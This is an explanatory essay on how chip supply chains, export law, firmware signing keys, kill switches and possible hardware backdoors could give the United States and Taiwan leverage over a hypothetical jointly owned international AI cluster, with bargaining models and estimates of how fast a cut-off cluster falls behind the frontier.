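# Chip supply and hardware backdoors in a jointly owned AI cluster

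## What would a jointly owned AI cluster be, and who would make its chips?

A jointly owned AI cluster, or joint cluster, is one or more large data centres for artificial intelligence that several states own and govern together. No such project exists. Companies own most of today's big AI data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on the AI industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Some researchers have worked out how governments could pool their money to build a cluster, because they expect the cost of the largest clusters to exceed most budgets and do not want a single country to control the most powerful AI systems.

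Suppose nine states sign a treaty, pay for a cluster together and vote on how to use it. Companies in one member state, the United States, design most of the chips, and Taiwan, which is not a member, manufactures them. The other eight members then share ownership of machines that they could not have built, that run low-level software they cannot rewrite, and that they can replace only by ordering from the same two places. The United States or Taiwan might be able to slow, restrict or stop the cluster without winning a vote.

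A member is a supplier state if a needed part of the hardware comes from its territory or falls under its law. It is a host state if part of the cluster is on its territory. In this case, the United States is both, and Taiwan is a supplier but not a member.

### Two designs for a joint project

The nine states come from *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It contains a plain-English draft of a treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". Forethought defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task a person can do, more cheaply. Forethought presents the proposal as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The details are still worth examining because few proposals of this size include them.

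Five of the founders (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) make up the Five Eyes, an alliance that already shares secret intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are included because the semiconductor industry depends on their companies, which in Forethought's view gives them "hard power when it comes to AI development". Taiwan should rank near the top by that test, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to take part. Under the proposal, Taiwan could apply later as an ordinary member.

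Owners would vote in proportion to their equity, or share of the investment. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders a combined 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, mainly those that have not trained very large models without permission, and later investors could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could also invest, but without votes. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone.

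Forethought would require major decisions to have two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founder condition protects the smaller members. Six of the nine founders have to agree, so any four can block a decision, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could do so together. The draft treaty in the same note contains only the condition on votes. The United States would then need a little less than 15% of the votes on top of its own share, and it could get these from later investors even if all eight other founders objected. For South Korea or the Netherlands, this difference matters more than a few percentage points of equity.

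The list of major decisions includes which company develops the AI, what principles the AI has to follow, when to deploy a model and how to amend the treaty, but it does not include buying chips. Under the current draft, a simple majority would choose the chip supplier, so the decision would fall to the United States, whose companies are the main candidates.

Half of the cluster's computing power would be in the United States and half in the territory of other founders. Forethought favours placing half in the United States because electricity is generally cheaper there, new power supply is easier to add than in many other countries, and the US government would be more willing to sign the agreement. To guard against the United States seizing the data centres, every founder would have access to kill switches and hold part of the encrypted model.

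The proposal is named after Intelsat, the organisation that the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries set up in 1964 to own a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces its early history. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and important decisions needed a further 12.5% from other members. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, found that they lacked the technology, and settled for the best terms they could get. As Forethought notes, the comparison with AI is loose here because the United States depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites. It could build and launch a satellite without them, but at present it needs machines, memory and manufacturing from abroad to make a leading AI chip.

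A second, older design gives the United States more control. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, sketches a partnership between the US government, allied governments and leading companies. The allies include Taiwan, and the companies include the American chip designer Nvidia, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. The clusters would be in the United States, protected by its security services. Belfield considers several voting systems but thinks none of them likely. He expects the US government to decide after notifying or consulting its partners, who could object and, as a last resort, leave. His model is the Joint Strike Fighter, the programme behind the F-35 aircraft, in which allies share the cost and receive limited access.

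Both designs would still depend on chips from Taiwan, home of the main manufacturer, but they give Taiwan different roles. Forethought's treaty would not give it a founder's seat, while Belfield would let it join and take part in discussions but not vote.

### One accelerator, from design to rack

The cluster's chips would be accelerators, which are built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. Producing an accelerator and getting it running in a data centre takes many steps, and few companies can do any one of them. Belfield compares this supply chain with the nuclear trade. Each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

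**Design software.** A leading accelerator contains tens of billions of transistors or more, far too many to place by hand. Engineers describe in code what the circuit should do, and specialised software turns the description into a layout of transistors and wires. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA supply most of this software. All three have their headquarters in the United States, though Siemens EDA has a German owner. Designers also license finished blocks of circuitry from other firms, so they don't design the whole chip themselves.

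Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips, though its share depends on what is counted. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts it at about three-fifths of AI computing power. *摩根大通分析师：英伟达AI算力合约份额从83%降至39%* (2026), on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, cites a strategist at the bank JPMorgan who says Nvidia's share of AI chip revenue reached 83% in 2023 to 2025, but its chips make up only 39% of the computing infrastructure that leading AI developers have contracted to buy. The fall is much smaller for the United States as a whole, because most of Nvidia's biggest rivals are also American. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, shows that the biggest designers are Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and only Huawei is not American.

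Some of these designers work with other companies. According to Epoch AI, Google develops its TPUs with Broadcom, another American company, and Amazon has had help on its Trainium chips from the American company Marvell and the Taiwanese company Alchip. A buyer who wants to know who could have altered a design therefore has to consider these partners as well as the company whose name is on the chip.

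**Lithography machines.** Manufacturers print the layout onto silicon with light, one layer at a time. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. ASML buys its mirrors from Zeiss in Germany, and Japanese companies supply much of the light-sensitive chemical coating for the silicon. This explains why the Netherlands, Germany and Japan are three of the four supply-chain founders on Forethought's list. None of them makes leading accelerators, but the factories that do would struggle without their products.

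**Fabrication.** A foundry manufactures chips to other companies' designs. TSMC, the largest, took a record 72.5% of the world foundry market by revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). South Korea's Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to a Newtalk report on the same data, 蘇 (2026), *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*.

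The 72.5% figure understates how much an AI cluster depends on TSMC, because it includes simple chips for cars and household goods. Today's leading accelerators are made with advanced processes that the industry labels 5 and 3 nanometres, and TSMC has the vast majority of world capacity for these, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD compete for customers, but all four are moving their accelerators to TSMC's 3-nanometre process in 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*.

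**High-bandwidth memory.** An accelerator can only work as fast as data reaches it, so it needs stacks of very fast memory right beside the processor. Three companies make this memory. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) reports their estimated shares of revenue for the second quarter of 2026 as 50% for SK hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for the American company Micron (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, cites an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. The order hardly matters for a joint cluster, since both companies are South Korean and together they hold more than four-fifths of the market. Memory is also the most expensive part of the chip, and by Epoch AI's estimate it made up 63%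 of spending on AI chip components at the end of 2025.

**Packaging.** The processor and the memory arrive as separate pieces of silicon that must be joined. Leading chips use a process that TSMC calls CoWoS, which places the pieces side by side on a thin layer of silicon full of very fine wiring. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space, as Epoch AI explains. TSMC controls nearly all CoWoS capacity, but some orders it cannot handle now go to other companies. TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026) names SPIL of Taiwan and the American companies Amkor and Intel.

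Packaging has held back the whole industry. Epoch AI calculates that in 2025 the four big American designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, measured by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. In principle, there was enough silicon for more accelerators, but not enough packaging capacity and memory to finish them.

**Server assembly.** Assemblers mount the accelerators on boards with ordinary processors, network chips, power supplies and cooling, and fit the boards into racks. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do most of this work for AI servers, partly in factories outside Taiwan. American firms such as Dell and Supermicro also sell complete systems. A typical server contains a small management chip that lets an operator restart the machine or reload its software remotely. The chip runs its own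 software, often from yet another supplier.

**Firmware and updates.** Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and manages it. The chip's maker usually writes it and marks each version as genuine with a signing key, a secret number that only the maker holds. At start-up the chip checks the mark and runs the firmware only if the mark is valid. This protects the owner against thieves and hackers, but it also prevents the owner from replacing the firmware with its own. Faults and security holes turn up for years after delivery, and the fixes have to come from whoever holds the key. An American designer therefore stays involved in the cluster for years after the chips are delivered, and its share of this step is roughly its share of the cluster's chips.

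The same kind of cryptography allows attestation, in which a chip produces a signed statement of its identity and the software it is running. The members of a joint cluster could use these statements to check on one another, but they would have to trust the company that put the keys into the chip.

The table sets these steps beside Forethought's membership list.

| Step | Leading companies | Home of the leading companies | Place in Forethought's design |
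|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States (Siemens EDA has a German owner) | Founders |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | United States | Founder with 52% of votes |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | Founder |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | May apply as an ordinary member |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung | South Korea | Founder |
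| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | May apply as an ordinary member |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan | May apply as an ordinary member |
| Firmware and updates | The chip's designer | Mostly United States | Founder with 52% of votes |

American influence over chip supply is greater than the table suggests, because it extends beyond companies on American soil. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes US licensing rules that cover powerful AI chips if they contain American components, or if the manufacturer used American tools or software. An accelerator made in Taiwan can easily meet these conditions. The definition of a supplier state therefore includes law as well as territory.

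### Three kinds of supplier power

All of this gives suppliers power, but in forms that work differently and call for different defences.

The simplest form is withholding supply. It works where a supplier sits at a chokepoint, a step that few actors control and that nobody can soon replace. TSMC holds such a position in fabrication and packaging. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, an analysis in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, reports that people in the supply chain heard an increasingly explicit assertion of bargaining power in TSMC's October earnings call. The Decoder cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that TSMC will be unable to build enough capacity for at least two more years. In a shortage that long, a supplier can withhold chips by moving a customer down the queue, without refusing the order outright. Withholding supply does not affect chips that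 are already installed, which keep running.

Those chips are subject to disclosed control, in which the maker keeps some hold over the hardware after delivery and the buyer knows it. The signing key is one example. Another is the hardware-enabled mechanism, a disclosed function in a chip that reports on or limits how the chip is used. CNAS notes that some chip companies already sell operating licences that let them switch off certain features remotely. It also describes a stronger version for AI chips, in which a chip slows down or stops once it has used up its licence. That would be a kill switch, a term that covers any means of disabling hardware at a distance or by command. Members of a joint cluster may dislike such functions, but they can read the documentation, ask for changes and write conditions into the treaty before they sign.

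A hardware backdoor is an undisclosed function in a chip or its firmware that lets someone other than the owner monitor the chip, alter its work or stop it. A backdoor built into the circuit itself, during design or manufacture, is called a hardware Trojan. In principle, any company in the supply chain that can change the circuit or firmware could add a backdoor, with or without its government's knowledge. The United States would have its best opportunities in design and firmware, and Taiwan in fabrication, packaging and assembly.

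Disclosed and hidden control differ in what the members know, though the technology may be identical. An update that slows every accelerator in the cluster is disclosed control if the contract provides for it. The same update, signed with the same key, is a backdoor if it arrives inside a routine security fix that nobody outside the company can read. A defence against one kind of power also does not protect against another. Spare accelerators would keep the cluster running if deliveries stopped, but if the installed chips contain a backdoor, spares from the same production run probably contain it too.

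## When does supplying the chips give a member power over the project?

A member has power over the project if it can get the others to do something they would otherwise refuse, such as delaying a model or giving up computing time. Supplying most of the hardware does not guarantee this power. For example, a member that sells the project all of its network cables would gain nothing by threatening to stop if another company could deliver the same cables next week.

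A threat to withhold a part works only if the other members cannot replace the part before they need it. The supplier must also be able to bear losing the trade better than the other members can bear losing the part. Finally, the other members must believe that the supplier would carry out the threat, which they may doubt if doing so would ruin the supplier's own largest company.

### Dependence and market share

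The classic account of dependence in trade is Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) summarises its argument. Hirschman studied how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain as much leverage as possible over its neighbours. He argued that trade can give one country power over another even when both choose it and both gain. The gains can be unequal, and the side that would lose more from a break has more reason to give way. *International Power* (Liu and Yang, 2025) builds a model on the same idea, in which a country has leverage over a trading partner that depends more on its exports than it does on the partner's.

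Maggiori (2026), in *Geoeconomics*, gives a simplified formula for the percentage loss that a target suffers when a powerful state cuts off a product:

loss ∝ s × 1/(σ − 1) × −ln(1 − ω)

Here s is the share of the target's spending that goes on that kind of product, and ω is the part of it that the powerful state controls. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily buyers can switch to another source.

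The last term rises steeply as the state nears full control of supply. It is 1.6 when the state controls 80%, 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. A rival that grows from 1% to 10% of the market therefore halves the threat, while growing from 10% to 20% cuts it by only about another 30%. Clayton and his co-authors similarly find that an alternative to the dollar with a tenth of the market would barely reduce America's dominance of world finance, but would protect a medium-sized economy from much of its pressure.

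The middle term matters just as much. Maggiori uses a σ of 6 for most goods and 1.6 for financial services. With equal spending and equal market shares, losing financial services would hurt about eight times as much as losing other goods. These figures describe whole sectors, not accelerators, for which σ depends heavily on how much time a project has to switch suppliers. A project planning a cluster for the 2030s could pay a designer to adapt its chips to another foundry, but a project that needs to start training next month wouldn't have time.

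The formula also shows why a government can have more leverage than any of its companies. A buyer that falls out with Nvidia can buy from Google or AMD instead, but a US export rule could stop all three from selling to it.

### Cutting others off and watching them

Some suppliers also gain power from their position in a wider network. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) calls it "weaponized interdependence" when an actor can exploit such a position to gain a bargaining advantage. The idea comes from Farrell and Newman (2019), who argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs. Newcomers connect to the hubs that most others already use, which makes those hubs even harder to leave.

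A state that controls a hub can refuse others access, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect information from what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people can watch everyone else. For example, before the First World War, British planners could see where strategic goods were going because so much of the world's trade, finance and insurance ran through Britain.

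A state can control a hub only if it has jurisdiction over the hub and laws that let it give orders to the company that runs it. Farrell and Newman compare two cases, SWIFT and the internet. SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment messages between some 11,000 financial institutions. The United States and its European allies could read SWIFT's data and cut countries off, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could make its companies hand over data without asking its allies, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other states out. Farrell and Newman present these cases as a first test of whether their theory is plausible, and neither case involves manufactured goods.

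Both effects could still arise in a joint cluster. The chip designer and the foundry would know how many accelerators the project had ordered, and when they were due, long before anyone switched them on. Engineers who help the project fix faults would learn how it uses the accelerators. If the supplier state can legally demand this information, it could know more about the plans for the cluster than the other owners do, even if no chip had a hidden function.

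### Bargaining after the money is spent

The project's bargaining position weakens once the members have paid for the cluster. Economists call this the hold-up problem. One partner makes an investment that is worth much less outside the partnership, and another then asks for better terms because the first would lose too much by leaving. A contract protects only partially, because it cannot specify what should happen in every situation.

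*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) illustrates the problem with a yacht. It costs the yacht's chef 100 to learn a style of cooking that is worth 240 to a rich customer and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef later needs both the skipper and the customer to agree before he can use his skill. An equal three-way split would give him only 80, so he never learns it, and all three lose. If the customer owns the yacht, he can hire a different skipper. The chef then splits the 240 only with the customer, so he receives 120 and learns the skill.

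The members of a joint cluster would build halls, power lines and cooling to suit a particular accelerator, and their engineers would write software for it. If the supplier asked for better terms after two years, the owners would be in a weak position to refuse because they would already have spent most of the money.

The new demands may be political rather than about chips or prices. Carnegie (2014), in *States Held Hostage*, examines cases in which a state avoids a worthwhile investment because the investment would help another state extract political concessions. She finds that membership of the World Trade Organization increases trade most between politically dissimilar states, and that it also raises fixed investment. She attributes this to the organization helping to enforce agreements, which gives members less to fear. Hold-up can therefore harm a joint cluster even if no supplier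 ever makes a threat, because Canada or South Korea might expect one and contribute less or stay out.

Hart and Moore also distinguish a right to an asset's profits from control of the asset, which they define as the ability to exclude others from using it. A treaty could easily confuse these two meanings of ownership. Under Forethought's plan, all nine founders would own equity, but a company able to lock the accelerators would have some control without buying a share.

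### How a second supplier changes the split

Hart and Moore divide the gains from cooperation using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Imagine that the parties join a venture one at a time, in random order. Each receives the value that the venture gains at the moment it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders. As a formula, party i receives

φᵢ = Σ [(k − 1)! (n − k)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

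The sum covers every group S that includes i. Here k is the number of parties in S, n is the number in the whole venture, and v(S) is the value that S can create without the other parties.

Suppose a working cluster is worth 100, and the project and its only chip designer must work together to create any of that value. They can join in two possible orders, and whoever joins second adds 100, so each party gets 50 on average.

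If a second designer offers equally good chips, the three parties can join in six orders. The project adds 100 in the four orders where it does not come first, so it gets 66.7. Each designer adds 100 only in the one order where the project joins first and that designer second, so each gets 16.7.

Suppose that nobody can make the chips without a particular foundry. With one designer, the project, the designer and the foundry are all essential. Only the last to join adds anything, and each is equally likely to be last, so each gets 33.3. With two designers, the four parties can join in 24 different orders. A designer adds 100 only if it joins after the project and the foundry but before the other designer, which happens in two of the 24 orders. Each designer therefore gets 8.3, and the project and the foundry share the remaining 83.3 equally.

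| Parties | Project | Each designer | Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project, one designer | 50 | 50 | none involved |
| Project, two designers | 66.7 | 16.7 | none involved |
| Project, one designer, foundry | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Project, two designers, foundry | 41.7 | 8.3 | 41.7 |

When the foundry is essential, adding a second designer gives the foundry and the project an extra 8.3 each. If the project paid to bring in that designer, half the benefit would go to the foundry, which would have paid nothing. Adding the designer could still determine whether anyone builds the cluster. If members had to spend 40 on buildings and power before bargaining, they would lose money with one designer, because they could expect only 33.3 in return, but would come out slightly ahead with two.

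These numbers depend on strong assumptions, including that the two designers compete. Nvidia and AMD do, but a single US order could stop both from supplying the project. If the government is willing to give that order, the row with one designer applies. Competition between truly independent designers could also leave them with less than the Shapley value suggests. The core, another concept from game theory, keeps only the splits that no group of parties could improve on by breaking away. It would give two identical designers nothing, because the project and the foundry could always replace one with the other.

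The example also assumes that the foundry has no other customers. Suppose it could earn 40 by selling the same capacity elsewhere. With one designer, the foundry would first receive that 40, its outside option, and the three parties would split the remaining 60 equally, giving the foundry 60 in total and the project and the designer 20 each. TSMC is in a similar position during the present shortage, since other customers would quickly take any capacity a joint cluster gave up.

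The example also assumes that the project bargains as a single party, and that the parties always reach a deal, know what everything is worth and lose nothing through delay. Real suppliers and buyers misjudge each other, and some threats go wrong. The project is jointly owned, and one of its owners, the United States, could be on both sides of the bargain.

### The United States and Taiwan

US export law has the widest reach. Its foreign direct product rules extend American licensing to many goods made abroad, so US officials can block a shipment from Taiwan to a data centre in Japan. The Commerce Department can change these rules without a new act of Congress. The United States therefore meets both of Farrell and Newman's conditions.

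Maggiori uses the Dutch company ASML to show how the foreign direct product rule works as a threat. The US government asks ASML to stop certain sales to Chinese customers, and can impose the rule on ASML if it refuses. Complying costs ASML some of its Chinese revenue, but refusing could cost it much more, because its machines contain parts from American suppliers. ASML will comply as long as it expects to lose less that way. Its earnings calls and analysts' reports from 2021 to 2025 record lower sales to China as a result of export controls. Successful threats of this kind are hard to count, because a target that gives in early is never punished.

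The United States can also combine threats. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) traces a dominant state's power to its ability to coordinate threats across separate economic relationships. The United States could threaten to cut off access to its banks or market as well as its chips, whereas a state with only one important product has fewer ways to increase pressure.

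American designers would probably lose little by refusing to supply a joint cluster during a shortage, because they could sell the same chips to other customers. The US government would lose more, because it would damage a project in which it had invested more than anyone else and give its partners a reason to look for other suppliers. It would also have little need to threaten to withhold chips over everyday matters, which its majority of the votes would already decide. Its power as a supplier would matter most for major decisions, which the other founders could block.

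Taiwan controls the factories themselves. Its Foreign Trade Act requires licences to export "strategic high-tech commodities", and in 2025 its government added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to the list of organisations these controls cover. Taiwan therefore has both the hub and the legal means to use it. By the first test, whether others can replace the part in time, its position is at least as strong as the United States'.

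The second test is harder for Taiwan, because TSMC cannot run its factories without foreign tools. The Federation of American Scientists' *Winning the Next Phase of the Chip War* puts the American share of the world market for chipmaking equipment at over 40%, and the combined American and Japanese share at more than two-thirds. If Taiwan stopped exports to the United States or its allies, they could withhold spare parts, software and engineers. Chips are also Taiwan's most important industry, so a long interruption would badly damage its own economy.

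Taiwan also depends on the United States for protection. China claims the island as its territory, and the United States is Taiwan's main supplier of weapons. US law commits the government to making defensive arms available to Taiwan, but no treaty obliges American forces to defend it. If Taiwan openly cut off chip supplies to the United States, it would endanger its most important source of military support, so Washington would have good reason to doubt a threat to do so.

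A threat against the project's smaller members would be easier to believe, especially if Washington did not object. Taiwan could also use its position less openly, by asking for a seat on the governing board while TSMC's customers competed for capacity, or by letting it be known that members of the project would have priority over outsiders. But TSMC has shareholders and long-standing customers, and its interests will not always match the government's. The government can refuse a licence, but it may find it much harder to make TSMC accept a customer or a price.

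Market share therefore does not measure how unequal the two positions are. Taiwan makes the part that is hardest to replace, but the United States has more ways to punish a refusal and is better protected against punishment. Taiwan's best protection is that the United States cannot carry out its strongest threats without cutting off its own chip supply.

### What the other supplier states could threaten

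The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea also control chokepoints, but using them would affect the cluster at different speeds. If South Korea stopped memory exports, assembly of new accelerators would stop soon, once stocks ran out. Foundries use up Japan's light-sensitive chemicals continuously, so they would struggle to go long without new supplies. A Dutch refusal to ship new lithography machines would take much longer to affect the cluster, since TSMC could keep using the machines it has. Stopping maintenance on those machines would have a faster effect.

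These states face American pressure too. US export rules already cover some high-bandwidth memory made in South Korea, and ASML's need for American parts limits the Dutch government's freedom to act. None of the three could easily win a dispute with Washington on its own. Together they could stop production of leading accelerators, but Farrell and Newman's work on shared hubs suggests that this would require close coordination, and each state would be tempted to make a separate deal.

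Forethought nevertheless sees such threats as one reason why the United States might agree to a joint project. It suggests that the essential supply-chain countries could threaten to stop supplying GPUs, extreme ultraviolet lithography machines or other necessary equipment, and to supply China instead. They could also ban their citizens from working on American AI projects, close their markets to American AI products, or threaten to start an independent programme, which Forethought calls an "Airbus for AGI" after the European aircraft maker. Allied countries might also buy as many chips as they can and promise to use them only in an international project. Forethought also mentions cyber attacks and strikes on data centres as threats that some countries could make against a purely American effort. However, the threat to withhold GPUs fits Taiwan much better than the four supply-chain founders,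 because none of the four makes the leading GPUs.

Forethought concedes that many of these steps look very unlikely today, but argues that the threats may not have to be very believable, because the United States would give up little by keeping control of most decisions. This is reasonable for small demands. Suppose American officials see a 5% chance that their allies will cause a loss of 200. The expected loss is 10, so giving up 5 to avoid it would be worthwhile, but giving up 50 would not. The allies' threats might therefore win them seats and consultation, but not the majority of votes or the main data centres.

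### Does mutual dependence restrain everyone?

All these states depend on one another, so each has a reason not to coerce the others. Clayton and colleagues add that coercion can weaken a dominant state over time, because customers who fear pressure build alternatives, and even a small alternative can remove much of that state's power. They conclude that such a state can gain by binding itself to rules that limit its demands. On this view, the United States would treat a joint cluster fairly to keep its partners buying American chips.

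The restraint depends on how much future trade is worth to the supplier. Suppose pressing the project for new terms would gain a supplier 50 at once but cost it 10 in lost trade in every later year that the relationship still matters. If the relationship has a 90% chance each year of still mattering the next, the expected loss is 90, so the supplier does better to hold back. If the chance is 50%, the expected loss is only 10, so the supplier does better to press for new terms.

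Advanced AI could cause such a fall. Forethought argues that countries would behave very differently if they believed that AGI was close and that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might soon follow, because they would risk losing all their power to whoever got there first. A government that expected a lasting lead would have little reason to worry about chip orders ten years later. Rivalry can override gains from trade in less extreme conditions too. *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models two great powers that profit from trading with each other, and shows that each may still limit its sales to contain the other.

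This is a serious objection to relying on mutual dependence, but it applies when American leaders expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Forethought itself thinks they are more likely to see AI as a very important technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. In that case, future trade and alliances would keep their value, and so would restraint. A belief that the decisive moment had arrived would also make the other members more dangerous to provoke, since they too would think they had little left to lose.

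Supplier states would differ greatly in their ability to respond in time. A Dutch ban on new lithography machines might not affect the cluster until the contest was over. South Korea could stop new accelerators from being finished but could not shut down those already running. If the last months of training mattered most, a state that could shut down the installed chips or take over the buildings housing them would have the strongest position. Under Forethought's plan, that would most likely be the United States, as the main host and the home of most chip designers.

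## What happens if a supplier stops deliveries or support?

A supplier can stop delivering new accelerators, stop repairing the ones it has delivered, or stop updating their software. None of these would switch the cluster off unless the chips contain a kill switch or a licence that expires. A running accelerator needs electricity, cooling and data, and its supplier provides none of them. The damage would build up over time, at a different speed in each case.

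### New chips, repairs and updates

If new deliveries stop, a finished cluster keeps its full capacity but stops growing. A half-built cluster is worse off, because the members have already paid for halls and power lines that now go unused.

Losing repairs would affect the machines themselves sooner. A data centre machine has more than 100 replaceable parts, according to *HardwareDx* (2026), a paper on automated repairs, and any of them can fail. A server with eight working accelerators can therefore stand idle because it lacks a much cheaper part. Technicians can take parts from one broken server to fix another, and many ordinary parts have several makers, but accelerator boards come only from the designer's own suppliers. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites IBM's AI clusters, where 2–5% of the hardware failed each month and many of the failures needed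 repair by the vendor. If every failure became permanent, the cluster would lose between 22% and 46% of its hardware in a year, though the true loss would be lower because the owners could fix some of the faults themselves.

The end of software updates may go unnoticed for months, until someone finds a serious bug or security hole. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a firmware bug at Meta that caused a growing number of storage drives to fail by locking them into read-only mode. If the maker had ended support, an owner without its signing key could only have replaced the drives or worked around the bug.

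Owners can do much more about the software that runs on top of the firmware. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster of 128 second-hand Nvidia V100 GPUs and ran it for a year without vendor support. These chips are three generations older than Nvidia's Blackwell series and sell for about $60 each. The team wrote its own program for serving language models and ran a 70-billion-parameter model at useful speeds, though old chips need far more electricity than new ones for the same output. The experiment suggests that a cluster could stay useful for years without its supplier, at least for running models that already exist.

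### Why a working cluster still loses ground

The members of a joint cluster would be paying to stay near the frontier, the largest clusters anyone has, and the frontier moves quickly. Suppose the cluster starts level with it and then receives no new chips. After t years its relative size is

((1 − f)/g)^t

Here f is the share of accelerators that fail each year without being replaced, and g is the factor by which the frontier grows each year. With f at 9% and g at 2.3, the cluster falls to 0.91/2.3, or about 40%, of the frontier after one year and 16% after two. Most of the fall comes from the frontier's growth, since the figures would still be 43% and 19% if no chips failed.

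The 9% comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. TrendForce reports that GPU faults interrupted the training 148 times in 54 days, and GPU memory faults another 72 times. At that rate, a year's interruptions would equal about 9% of the number of GPUs. But an interruption doesn't necessarily mean that a chip has died. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting interrupted training, cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the software resolved 73% of failures.

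Newer data from Meta suggest a lower rate. Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. At eight GPUs per server, that is 10.5 interruptions a year per 100 GPUs. Faults in the GPU or its memory caused just under a third of them, or about 3.3% a year, compared with the old figure of 9%. The rate may be higher in larger clusters. Meta's engineers put it at one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, which is nearly three times as many interruptions per GPU as in the smaller job.

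Permanent losses seem to be lower still. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* looks at records from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled section, more than 95% of GPUs survived three years. After six years, survival ranged from above 90% in the coolest positions to just over 60% in the warmest. Modern accelerators draw more power and may wear out sooner. A constant f also probably understates losses in later years.

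Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of computing capacity at 2.6 times in the year to November 2026. Epoch AI also finds that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. The second figure is the better guide for a project that wants to train the most capable models.

| Assumptions | f | g | After 1 year | After 2 years |
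|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older figures | 9% | 2.3 | 40% | 16% |
| Latest figures, compared with total capacity | 3.3% | 2.6 | 37% | 14% |
| Latest figures, compared with the largest site | 3.3% | 3.3 | 29% | 9% |
| No failures, compared with the largest site | 0% | 3.3 | 30% | 9% |
| No repairs at IBM's highest failure rate | 46% | 3.3 | 16% | 3% |

The lower failure rate does not improve the result, because both newer growth figures are higher than 2.3. At the latest rates, the cluster would fall to half the size of the largest site in about seven months.

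A related formula shows how much work the members would still get out of it. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) deals with computers in space, where repairs are also hard to arrange, and adds up their output relative to a moving frontier:

(1 − e^(−(λ + γ)T))/(λ + γ)

λ is the continuous failure rate, γ the continuous growth rate of the frontier and T the number of years. The paper measures the frontier by performance per watt, but the same sum works for the size of clusters. With the latest figures, λ is 0.03 and γ is 1.19. In its first two years without deliveries, the cluster would do as much work as a frontier cluster does in about nine months. However long it ran after that, the total would never reach ten months.

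These results assume that the supplier cuts off only the joint cluster. If a crisis in Taiwan stopped deliveries to everyone, g would fall towards 1 and the cluster would keep about 97% of its relative size after a year. A supplier could also do damage by slowing deliveries. If each year it delivered enough for the cluster to double while the largest site grew 3.3 times, the cluster would fall to 61% of its original relative size after one year and 37% after two, and the supplier could blame the shortage.

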